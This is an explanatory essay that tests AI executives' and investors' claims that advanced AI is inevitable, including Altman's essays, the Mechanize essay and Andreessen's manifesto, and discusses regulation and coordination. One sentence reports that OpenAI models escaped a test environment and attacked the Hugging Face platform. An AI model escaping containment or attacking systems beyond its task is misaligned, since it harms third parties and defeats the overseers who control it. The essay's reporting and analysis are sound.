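# Claims by AI executives and technology investors that advanced AI is inevitable

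## What an inevitability claim is and how to examine one

In 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", a claim that leaves no room for people to decide against a technology. He was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, according to *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, in the newsletter Obsolete. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote as though people can make that decision. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he said that any technology that does not help human civilization to advance is a failure, and that "we should reject it".

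An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology, or some effect of it, will come about whatever people choose. Leaders of AI companies and their investors have made many such claims about advanced AI, usually while building or funding it. The claims matter outside the industry because, if they were true, legislatures would have no reason to debate whether to allow advanced AI, only how to adapt to it. Such claims predate the current AI boom. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* compares two statements from 1998. Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel said that "whatever can be done, will be done". Richard Seed, who wanted to clone human beings, said, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will," but no human clone has been confirmed in the twenty-eight years since.

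Most of the claims about AI concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Speakers define AGI differently. For Suleyman, it is usually the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI in purely commercial terms, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A company might earn that sum with software that still could not do much of what people do, so it helps to know which definition a speaker is using before judging whether AGI is inevitable.

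Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

Many AI leaders' statements draw on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The more careful version of this view is that firms and armies that decline a useful tool lose ground to competitors that adopt it, so the tool eventually spreads regardless of what any one of them would have preferred. This version doesn't require believing that machines have a will of their own. Determinism is a general view of history, while an inevitability claim concerns a particular technology, so a person can think AI is unstoppable without thinking the same of supersonic airliners.

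### Forecasts and inevitability claims

Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", and added that it might take longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the same year that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, also with a hedge. Axios' *Shield your eyes* collects both statements. They are forecasts of what will probably, or might, happen, and anyone can check them later. An inevitability claim goes further because it also covers what would happen under choices nobody has made yet, including the choice to stop developing AI.

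An outcome can be very likely without being inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95 per cent chance that governments leave AI development alone, in which case the probability of superintelligence by 2030 is 0.95. There is a 5 per cent chance that they ban it and enforce the ban, in which case the probability is 0.10. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.91. A forecast of 91 per cent would be right, but a ban would still cut the chance to one in ten. Superintelligence would be inevitable only if the probability were close to 1 in both cases.

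People do hold one view without the other. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* that Suleyman expects AI to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. Yet Suleyman also thinks people may refuse a technology. Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including About AI* (2018) is an example of the opposite combination. Its title warns against forecasting, but the essay compares technological change to a train "not equipped with brakes".

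AI's rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 supports many of the forecasts of speed and counts against some of the doubters. In a survey from early 2025 that the AI Now Institute cites, 76 per cent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Late that year, O'Sullivan complained in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that researchers had been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. Neither is much of a guide to the pace of AI now. But the progress happened because people chose to pay for it. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, says that pushing the frontier slightly forward costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The past two years are therefore good evidence of what happens if nobody stops, but very little evidence of what happens if people do.

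Borretti also objects that these claims lack a date. Almost anything will happen over a million years, so "inevitable" without a date means almost nothing, yet people offer it as a reason to build superintelligence today. Borretti proposes calling a technology "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone might say, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. This is an improvement because a ban that could hold for longer than n years would prove the claim wrong.

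### Weak and strong inevitability

In an August 2026 article in Fast Company Middle East, *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?*, business author and entrepreneur Faisal Hoque distinguishes two senses of inevitability. Weak inevitability is the claim that existing AI knowledge and capabilities will not disappear. Strong inevitability is the claim that nobody can avoid a particular future, such as superintelligence within years or AI throughout the economy.

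Hoque accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one, because these futures need a continuing supply of chips, energy, land, capital, regulation and, above all, customers. Hoque compares AI to nuclear power. In the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that more than 1,000 reactors would be running in the United States by 2000. In March 2026 there were 96, even though engineers still knew how to build them.

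The weak claim is not trivial. Brake, who also speaks of strong and weak inevitability, argues in *The Best Resistance is a Demonstrated Alternative* that AI would keep disrupting work even if the tools never improved. Hoque perhaps makes the weak claim too broad by counting commercial incentives among the things that will not vanish, since a tax or a liability rule can change an incentive but cannot make people forget a published method.

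A text can start from the weak claim and arrive at the strong one without marking the step. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay by three founders of the start-up Mechanize, does this. To show how little control societies have over technology, it cites two failed restrictions. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. Both cases support the weak claim that existing knowledge spreads. The essay even allows that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible". Yet its next heading is "Full automation is inevitable", and it closes on an "inexorable march" towards full automation. The two cases don't support that conclusion, because whether firms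 replace all their workers depends on prices, laws, what customers will accept and how well the machines work.

Barnett and colleagues also make a better argument. AI can in principle do any task, they argue, so a country that declines it will fall behind, and AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only helps them. They limit this argument to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. That excludes human cloning, which they admit looks like a counterexample, because a clone would take decades to be of any competitive use. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that this is total technological determinism, and that societies can influence which technologies they develop before others. Barnett and colleagues end their own essay by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which implies that people's choices can at least affect the timing.

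Hoque's reasoning also has a gap. An outcome can depend on human choices at every step and still be nearly impossible to avoid. Tomorrow's rush hour depends on many thousands of separate decisions, any of which could go the other way, but it will still happen. A defender of strong inevitability can argue that AI development is similar because each lab is free to stop, but doing so would not change the outcome.

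### The replacement argument

That defence is the replacement argument, which holds that one developer's restraint is pointless because another would build the same thing nearly as fast. Seed made it about cloning. Inside AI labs, according to Obsolete, it comes with the addition that the someone else would be less responsible. It needs four premises:

1. Developers know the method, at least well enough to be confident of getting there.
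2. Rivals are able to carry it out, having the money, chips and staff.
3. Rivals are willing to.
4. No agreement among them would hold.

If all four are true, a developer who holds back changes who builds the technology and hardly changes when.

Whether the method is known and whether rivals can use it are mostly factual questions that outsiders can investigate. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, with so few qualified people that they keep moving between the two. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the four biggest labs. Having so few companies supports the replacement argument in that a close second can take over quickly, but it also weakens the argument because a handful of companies is easier to watch than a hundred.

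Even here, the speakers have some influence on the facts. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 observes that technology leaders need to talk of inevitability to raise money for data, computing and energy, and that advanced AI becomes less inevitable without that money. Mechanize is a small example of the same influence. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize describes a coming shortage of realistic environments in which AI models can practise tasks, and says its immediate goal is to remove that shortage. Labs that get these environments become stronger competitors to one another.

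Rivals' willingness to go ahead depends partly on the speakers themselves, because they are one another's rivals. When Altman says that others would go ahead, those others include Amodei, and vice versa. Their attitudes can also change quickly. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported. Amodei had set out the most detailed plan, although in January he had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) records Altman's support for "pacing", meaning a deliberate slowing without a halt, and Musk's comment that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who held that each lab should see to its own safety, refused to join, as did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips. Endorsing a slower pace does not guarantee a slowdown, and one determined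 holdout might be enough to keep the race going. Still, an assumption made in August that the rivals' willingness was fixed would have needed revising in September.

The Cato Unbound essay answers that a useful technology needs to be accepted in only one country, and among many countries with different politics, one will always be willing. For a cheap technology, this argument is close to decisive. Frontier AI is so expensive that far fewer countries could develop it, and Borretti lists only the United States and China.

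An executive who tells the public that no agreement would hold, and who would have to sign it, is partly predicting their own conduct. Suleyman talks of rejecting bad technology but concedes in the same essay that there is a collective action problem, since less safe systems may develop faster. People often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Borretti in effect disputes that description. If superintelligence would destroy whoever built it along with everyone else, each side is better off holding back as long as the other does, so each needs assurance that the other will. Which description fits depends on how dangerous the builders think the technology is, and on whether each can check what the others are doing. Amodei proposes to make such checks possible by giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access"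 to the labs, and Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Amodei acknowledges that China's cooperation is harder to get.

At most, the argument shows that one developer acting alone achieves little. It doesn't apply to a law that binds all developers at once, unless the same four premises also hold between governments.

### Four questions to ask

Four questions help in examining any inevitability claim. What does the speaker say will happen, and by when? What grounds does the speaker give? What does the speaker want the listener to do? What does the speaker stand to gain?

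The Mechanize essay is easy to analyze in this way. It asserts that machines will take over virtually all human jobs, but gives no date. It bases this claim on competition and a record of simultaneous inventions, such as the aluminium process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found independently in 1886. It encourages readers to welcome automation and software engineers to apply for a job. Mechanize stands to gain staff and a larger market for its work.

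What the speaker wants is often the hardest part to pin down, because "inevitable" can imply several things. jodi7768 lists three: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build and adopt it as fast as you can. Only the first is a claim of fact, and a person could accept it and still want to delay AI for as long as possible, as most people do with death.

People who deny inevitability should face the same questions. Suleyman asserts that society can turn a technology down, but supports this mostly with a principle about what technology is for and gives little evidence that a refusal would work. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Suleyman as saying "we cannot just accelerate at all costs" and describes Microsoft as joining the race for superintelligence. A promise of human control sets the company apart from its competitors,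 and Suleyman's essay, like Mechanize's, ends by inviting readers to apply for a job. Hoque, whose companies serve business leaders, tells them that they have more influence over AI's course than most politicians.

A financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. A roofer who says that a roof leaks wants the work, but the roof may well leak. Axios remarks that an industry in need of hundreds of billions of dollars may have no choice but to promise paradise, but the promise could still be true. Some critics also suspect that people who really thought AI was inevitable would not work so hard to bring it about. Hoque notes that nobody writes manifestos about the sunrise, and The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* calls it curious that supposed believers use their wealth and power to impose AI on society. This inference is weaker than it looks,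 because people can have other reasons to act. Weather services issue warnings about storms that no one can stop, and an investor may be certain that AI is coming and still fight over who will own it.

A speaker's interest in the outcome affects how much weight an unsupported claim deserves. If an executive points to something others can check, such as how many companies have enough chips, the motive hardly matters. But if the only support is the executive's word that rivals will never slow down, listeners have to trust someone whose company is one of those rivals.

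## Sam Altman's statements, from a 2015 email to 2026

Sam Altman made the replacement argument before he had an AI company. On 25 May 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top fifty or so researchers, a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, and start-up-like pay for the staff if it worked. Musk replied that evening that this was "probably worth a conversation". OpenAI was announced that December. The exchange came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

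### From "it will happen" to "we should do it"

The email does little to establish the four premises of the replacement argument. Nobody knew the method in 2015. Earlier that year, Altman had written in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that people trying to emulate human intelligence might be "completely off track" or "one algorithm away". Google had the money and the staff, and Altman took its willingness for granted. He gave no reason to think an agreement to hold back would fail.

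He also used the argument before he was building anything, though it usually excuses a developer who already is. Staying out would have left no gap, while joining would add a competitor and might make Google hurry. To get from "it will happen anyway" to "we should do it", he needed two further premises: that the newcomer would handle the technology better than Google, and that its entry would not bring the date forward by enough to cancel the benefit. Altman argues for neither in the email, though the nonprofit and his promise to support all regulation suggest the first.

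In September 2017, OpenAI founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman doubted that it was enough for someone other than Google to build AGI. Sutskever, writing for both of them, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind, could create one, but they thought the structure then under negotiation could give Musk the same absolute control. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their own decisions.

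In 2015, Altman's interest in AI was real but fairly unfocused, and his job was funding start-ups. That June, he told an interviewer that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports this remark and his wish for the government to spend $100 billion on AI safety. In a second email to Musk, reproduced in *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* (Internal Tech Emails), he addressed conflicts of interest by proposing to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator equity, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build".

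### The 2015 posts

In his published writing that year, Altman sounded more alarmed than in the email and more hopeful about government. In part 1 of *Machine intelligence* he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it was very likely to arrive "at some point" but declined to say when, and he said people might not survive it. But if evolution was about to replace humans with something fitter, he wrote, "I feel we should fight it".

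Altman meant fighting it through regulation. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the United States and every other government to regulate AI development, ideally so as to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, work would continue only on computers cut off from any network, and self-improving software would need a human to approve each round of improvement.

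Altman expected companies to comply because he thought the likeliest builder was a well-funded group rather than a "lone wolf in a garage", and most venture firms and large companies don't want to break major laws. He also doubted that a little regulation would cost the United States its lead. These views count against the fourth premise, that no agreement would hold, and he wrote them only about three months before the email. The two positions can be reconciled, since Altman never proposed to stop the technology, only to control how people built it, and someone who thinks prevention is hopeless can still think supervision is worthwhile.

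His order of priorities is harder to reconcile with his alarm, because he planned to start the lab before asking for constraints. In the June email he told Musk that "the right plan with the regulation letter" was to wait until the lab was going and then release it. He had a tactical reason, since he expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

### Neither possible nor desirable to stop

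In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that because AGI's upside is so great, it did not believe it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". A great upside is a good reason for not wanting to stop, but it makes stopping impossible only if somebody will always pursue a prize that large, whatever the rules. The word "forever" also weakens the claim considerably, because a society that paused for thirty years and then resumed would not have refuted it.

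OpenAI did not treat the arrival of advanced AI as certain either. It acknowledged that progress "could hit a wall" and wrote that leading developers might need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models and slow down together at critical moments.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that preventing superintelligence would be hard as well as "unintuitively risky", since the rewards were tremendous, the cost of building it fell each year, the number of developers was growing rapidly, and it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail. The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*, went somewhat further than the three had.

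Of these reasons, the one about the technological path restates the conclusion. The number of developers was growing, but OpenAI had contributed to that growth. The claim about surveillance is hard to reconcile with the document's other proposals. The three called for an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency IAEA and a possible cap on yearly growth in capability, and inspectors who could enforce such a cap could presumably also stop growth altogether. They thought that tracking computing and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the inspectorate workable.

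Later proposals for a halt rely on the same idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, describes a scheme under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side could audit. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors would monitor an industry rather than a population. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI applications they already have. These schemes weaken the claim that only something like mass surveillance would work, though they don't show that anyone will sign such a treaty.

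The falling cost is the most important reason. As long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres, inspectors can count them. If the cost keeps dropping, inspectors will eventually have to look for much smaller ones, which would take roughly the surveillance that Altman and his co-authors described. Their argument is therefore fairly good against a permanent ban and much weaker against one meant to last ten or twenty years.

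### What the capital was for

OpenAI's need for money changed the organisation. Musk had suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In its published account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI says it thought a nonprofit was right at the time but later realised that its structure "would have to evolve to attract the capital necessary for the mission". In 2023 it still presented that structure as a safeguard. OpenAI capped shareholders' returns so that nobody would be tempted to "capture value without bound", and the nonprofit could override commercial interests. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit still existed when Musk's case came to trial in 2026 and had licensed its core technology to a for-profit subsidiary. Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that the founders had no idea they would have to build a product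 company, or that they "would need such a crazy amount of capital".

Altman posted the essay "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and though he was unsure of the date, he added "I'm confident we'll get there". He thought infrastructure would affect who benefited. Without enough of it, he wrote, AI would be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and "mostly a tool for rich people". His remedy was abundant computing, which takes a lot of energy and chips. Siegler, a technology writer, called this passage "the real meat of the meal" and noted that it was buried.

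Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) linked the essay to OpenAI's fundraising. It said Altman had "plenty of incentive" to explain how valuable AI could become, since the company was reportedly closing a round of around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion.

The sums then grew quickly. In "Abundant Intelligence", from September 2025, Altman (2025) described a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, which he thought would take years to achieve. He called more computing "the literal key to increasing revenue". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet* interpreted OpenAI's agreements with suppliers as a strategy to lock in computing and cloud resources on an unprecedented scale. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later put the deals of 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion, about 250 times the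 2024 funding round. That figure is an upper bound on commitments, not money spent. By May 2026, when a jury found for OpenAI against Musk, the company was worth $852 billion and preparing what could be one of the largest share offerings in history, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Altman has also had an interest in energy. He helped raise money for Helion, a fusion company that agreed in 2023 to sell power to Microsoft, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. So from 2024 onwards, he was recommending to the public a remedy that OpenAI itself needed to buy.

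### Can a future that needs building be inevitable?

Altman came closest to arguing that advanced AI is almost certain to be built in "Three Observations", posted in February 2025. His first observation was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times as much, two take a hundred times, so steady progress needs spending that grows exponentially. His second was that the cost of using AI of a given level falls about tenfold every twelve months. His third was that the economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially, so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

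The third observation could mean that a future that needs investment will happen regardless. If the returns are that large, another investor can take the place of one who pulls out, so the replacement argument applies to capital as well as to labs. This forecast has held up well so far. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold in the twenty months after "The Intelligence Age".

The claim still falls short of inevitability. Altman limited it to the near future, and it concerns what investors will do if the law allows it. Data centres need permits, power lines and factories, which governments and local communities can refuse. Altman made a similar point in "Abundant Intelligence", where he wrote that other countries were building chip plants and energy supply much faster than the United States, and that he wanted to "help turn that tide". The claim is also partly circular, since talk of inevitability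 helps raise the money the outcome depends on. An inevitable outcome would happen whether or not people believed the prediction.

The first two observations imply that a handful of financiers and governments could delay the most advanced system, because its cost keeps rising, but that last year's system becomes harder to hold back as its cost falls. Altman's tenfold figure is for the cost of using a model, but suppose, for illustration, that the cost of building one fell as fast. A system that cost $100 billion to build today would cost $100 million in three years. Under that assumption, the first superintelligence could be prevented for a while, but imitations of it could hardly be prevented at all.

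"The Intelligence Age" avoids some of these difficulties by making only access to AI depend on infrastructure. It presents AI's arrival as certain and leaves the public to decide only whether there will be enough to go round. This is an effective way to ask for data centres because it leaves out the option of having less AI overall. But access and arrival can't be fully separated. By Altman's own logarithmic rule, a shortage of chips would make AI scarcer and also delay superintelligence. He had written that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold all of these.

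### Past the event horizon

Altman made his most definitive statement in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from inside which nothing returns, and the singularity is the supposed point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. Altman argued that AI progress was reinforcing itself. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and the money AI earns pays for more data centres. He added that robots might one day build other robots. He thought systems that could work out new insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

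Altman presented the process as settled, including some of its social effects. He said that progress "will keep accelerating", that whole classes of jobs will go, and that people will adapt. But he made the good outcome conditional on developers first solving alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He introduced this as what the best path "might be".

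Reactions focused on the essay's tone. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a friendly reading, took the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform, starting with a title that makes superintelligence sound "manageable and even mundane". Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing it but objected that he was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Both saw the essay as meant to reassure. Readers have little reason to ask for change if they accept that the takeoff has started and that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable".

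In December 2025, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* that within ten more years "we are almost certain to build superintelligence", where "we" means OpenAI. But the same essay describes the company's previous ten years as a success from "a deeply uncertain start and against all reasonable odds". In *Reflections* he had gone further, writing that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart after the board fired him in 2023 if two friends had not stepped in. His forecast is compatible with these histories if OpenAI's success depended on luck and the development of the technology did not. In that case somebody else would have built much the same thing without OpenAI, but Altman's histories of the company don't suggest that he thinks so.

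### 2026: already here, and in need of limits

In February 2026, Altman told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence could soon do a chief executive's job better than he could (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July, days after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a sceptic, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who objected that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

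Whether Altman was right depends on which singularity he meant. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, meant an unmistakable break. Altman's version happens "bit by bit", so, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new capability can count as another sign that it has begun. That makes the claim easy to support and very hard to refute. In July Altman said the singularity was under way, but in a podcast released on 6 December he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", which places it in the future.

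On that podcast Altman also said he was not very confident that developers could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people, so there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports him as saying that governments would need to restrict how intelligent models become relative to people. He described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found this hard to accept. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants the labs to agree on common limits.

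Altman had supported limits on "how fast" before. He wanted human approval for each round of self-improvement in 2015, proposed a capped growth rate in 2023, and supported pacing in September 2026. Limiting "how far" goes against his earlier position. If governments kept a ceiling on AI's intelligence relative to people, some kinds of superintelligence would never arrive, and in 2023 OpenAI had thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop development forever. The ceiling would also be hard to enforce for the reason he gave then, since exceeding it would get cheaper every year. He may think of the ceiling as temporary, but if not, he has changed his mind about what people can prevent.

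It is unclear whether Altman has a business interest in asking for common limits on AI. They would bind OpenAI's competitors and might protect its position as one of the leading companies. But OpenAI is preparing to sell shares based on its expected growth, and it does not obviously gain when its chief executive asks governments to cap what its products can do.

### Gradual release and the rivals it created

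The best defence of Altman's course is that, if he can't prevent AGI, he should help make the transition to it gradual. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people, lawmakers and institutions can adjust to systems they have used, while mistakes still do fairly little harm. Planning without that experience is difficult, since most expert predictions in the field have been wrong.

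According to the copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on LessWrong, many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come early and for the step from AGI to more powerful systems to be slow. One reason was the "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power that a new method could use at once. For example, if someone discovers the decisive method when developers can get ten million suitable chips, capability jumps much more than if the discovery comes years earlier, when they can get only a million. After an early discovery, developers use new chips as they become available, which spreads the change over years. OpenAI also thought that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early.

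Altman wrote in *Ten years* that gradual release was controversial at first but had been "one of our best decisions ever" and was now the industry standard. Hundreds of millions of people learned what language models can do by using one, which no white paper could have achieved. Legislators who have tried a chatbot are probably better prepared to regulate the next model than those who have only read about one.

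Competitors also learn from releases. In *Reflections*, Altman called ChatGPT's launch the tipping point of the AI revolution and said OpenAI had not expected it to be one. He wrote that the launch "kicked off a growth curve like nothing we have ever seen" in the company, the industry and the world. He added that some colleagues had split off and become competitors. One of them was Dario Amodei, whom he had singled out for thanks in the second of his 2015 posts. Six months after ChatGPT's launch, Altman and his co-authors listed the rapidly growing number of developers among the reasons nobody could stop superintelligence.

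The defence of gradual release depends on society having enough time to adapt between one system and the next, and a launch that draws in more competitors and capital shortens that time. A defender can reply that another lab would have released something similar before long, so OpenAI's 2022 launch brought the date forward by perhaps a year or two. No one can test that claim, but even a year or two would be a serious loss on the defence's own terms.

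The overhang argument has a similar weakness. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects that a company which wants AGI early because chips are scarce should not be trying to make them abundant. One commenter replied that the post misunderstood what a fast takeoff is. Altman's position has some merit, because chips put to use as soon as they are made are not sitting idle for a new method to exploit. But labs can switch chips from serving customers to running a new method within days, and a world that adds a gigawatt of chips every week has many available to switch.

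## Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and accelerationist investors

Altman predicted that investors would keep putting more money into AI. Marc Andreessen, himself an investor, has published a theory of why growth should never stop. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. In June 2023 he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which divided the people who wanted to regulate AI into "Baptists", who sincerely feared it, and "bootleggers", who expected to profit from the rules. That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) set out a broader theory of markets and technology, with AI near its centre. It is about 5,000 words long, and many of its sentences begin with "We believe".

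### The techno-capital machine

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the British philosopher Nick Land. Techno-capital means markets and technology seen as one self-reinforcing process. As Andreessen describes it, the process is a loop:

1. A high price shows entrepreneurs that people want more of something than sellers supply.
2. Entrepreneurs compete to supply it, and the successful ones find ways to make more with less.
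3. The price falls, which leaves buyers with money to spare.
4. Buyers want other things, because human wants are endless.
5. Entrepreneurs invent new goods to meet those wants, and the loop begins again.

Andreessen says that a fall in price is the same as a raise for everyone who buys the product. If a household spends $5,000 a year on a product and a new way of making it cuts the price by 80 per cent, the household can buy the same amount for $1,000 and has $4,000 left for other things.

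Andreessen says the loop becomes a spiral because the best ideas survive competition and combine into better ones. He cites Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that technological advances speed up further advances. He says the spiral has been running for hundreds of years and "never ends".

Much of this is ordinary economics, and the growth of the past three centuries supports it. The claim that growth never ends needs more support. If each turn of the loop added half as much as the turn before, the gains would be 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and the total would keep rising but never exceed 2. Growth is unlimited only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. They haven't so far, but that doesn't show they never will.

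Andreessen argues that growth can come only from population, natural resources and technology. He says populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources have sharp limits, so "the only perpetual source of growth is technology". This shows that any perpetual growth must come from technology, but not that growth is perpetual.

Andreessen also argues that the public gets nearly all the benefit of new technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But that estimate is an average over past inventions, which makes it a poor guide to a technology that might seriously harm people who never bought it.

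### Intelligence and the cost of delay

The spiral's two main resources, according to Andreessen, are intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the power to make them real". He thinks intelligence is growing in three ways. More clever people around the world are joining the economy, people and machines are combining into systems such as companies, and AI is raising the abilities of both. AI has a special place in the theory because a machine that produces ideas speeds up every step that depends on them, while a better washing machine only makes laundry cheaper. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff", but he gives no date.

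Andreessen concludes from this that slowing AI is morally wrong. He says AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The arithmetic behind this is correct, but Andreessen never compares the deaths a delay would cause with the deaths it might prevent. If an AI system would prevent a million deaths a year, introducing it a year late means a million more deaths. There are about eight billion people, so an added risk of 1 in 8,000 that AI kills everyone also amounts to a million deaths on average. A year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than that. Whether it would do so is uncertain, since a year that developers don't use for safety work may remove hardly any risk.

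In the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. He also asked about the lives that AI could end. The first question was reasonable in 2023 but has less force now, because the slower pace that the biggest labs endorsed in September 2026 would affect general-purpose models. Doctors and scientists also use these models, so the slower pace might well delay some cures. Andreessen does not answer the second question in his manifesto.

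The accusation of murder also assumes that people can slow AI down. If its progress were inevitable, nobody could commit the crime.

### Enemies of a machine that never stops

Andreessen devotes a long passage to "the enemy", by which he means bad ideas rather than bad people. He writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names that include sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, risk management and existential risk. He also counts central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" among the enemies. He most harshly criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a new technology until its makers can show it is reasonably safe. Meyer replied that risk management and ethics needn't prevent the future Andreessen wants, and could help decide which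 route to it suits society.

These enemies are a problem for his theory that the machine never stops. He has little reason to fight them unless they can stop it, in which case its future depends on politics. Andreessen thinks they have already won once. He says that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the large-scale use of nuclear power, that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission", and that the same ideas will threaten fusion. Richard Nixon wanted a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. The country didn't build them, but Andreessen treats nuclear power as a matter of choice when he writes that "we can now, anytime we decide we want to".

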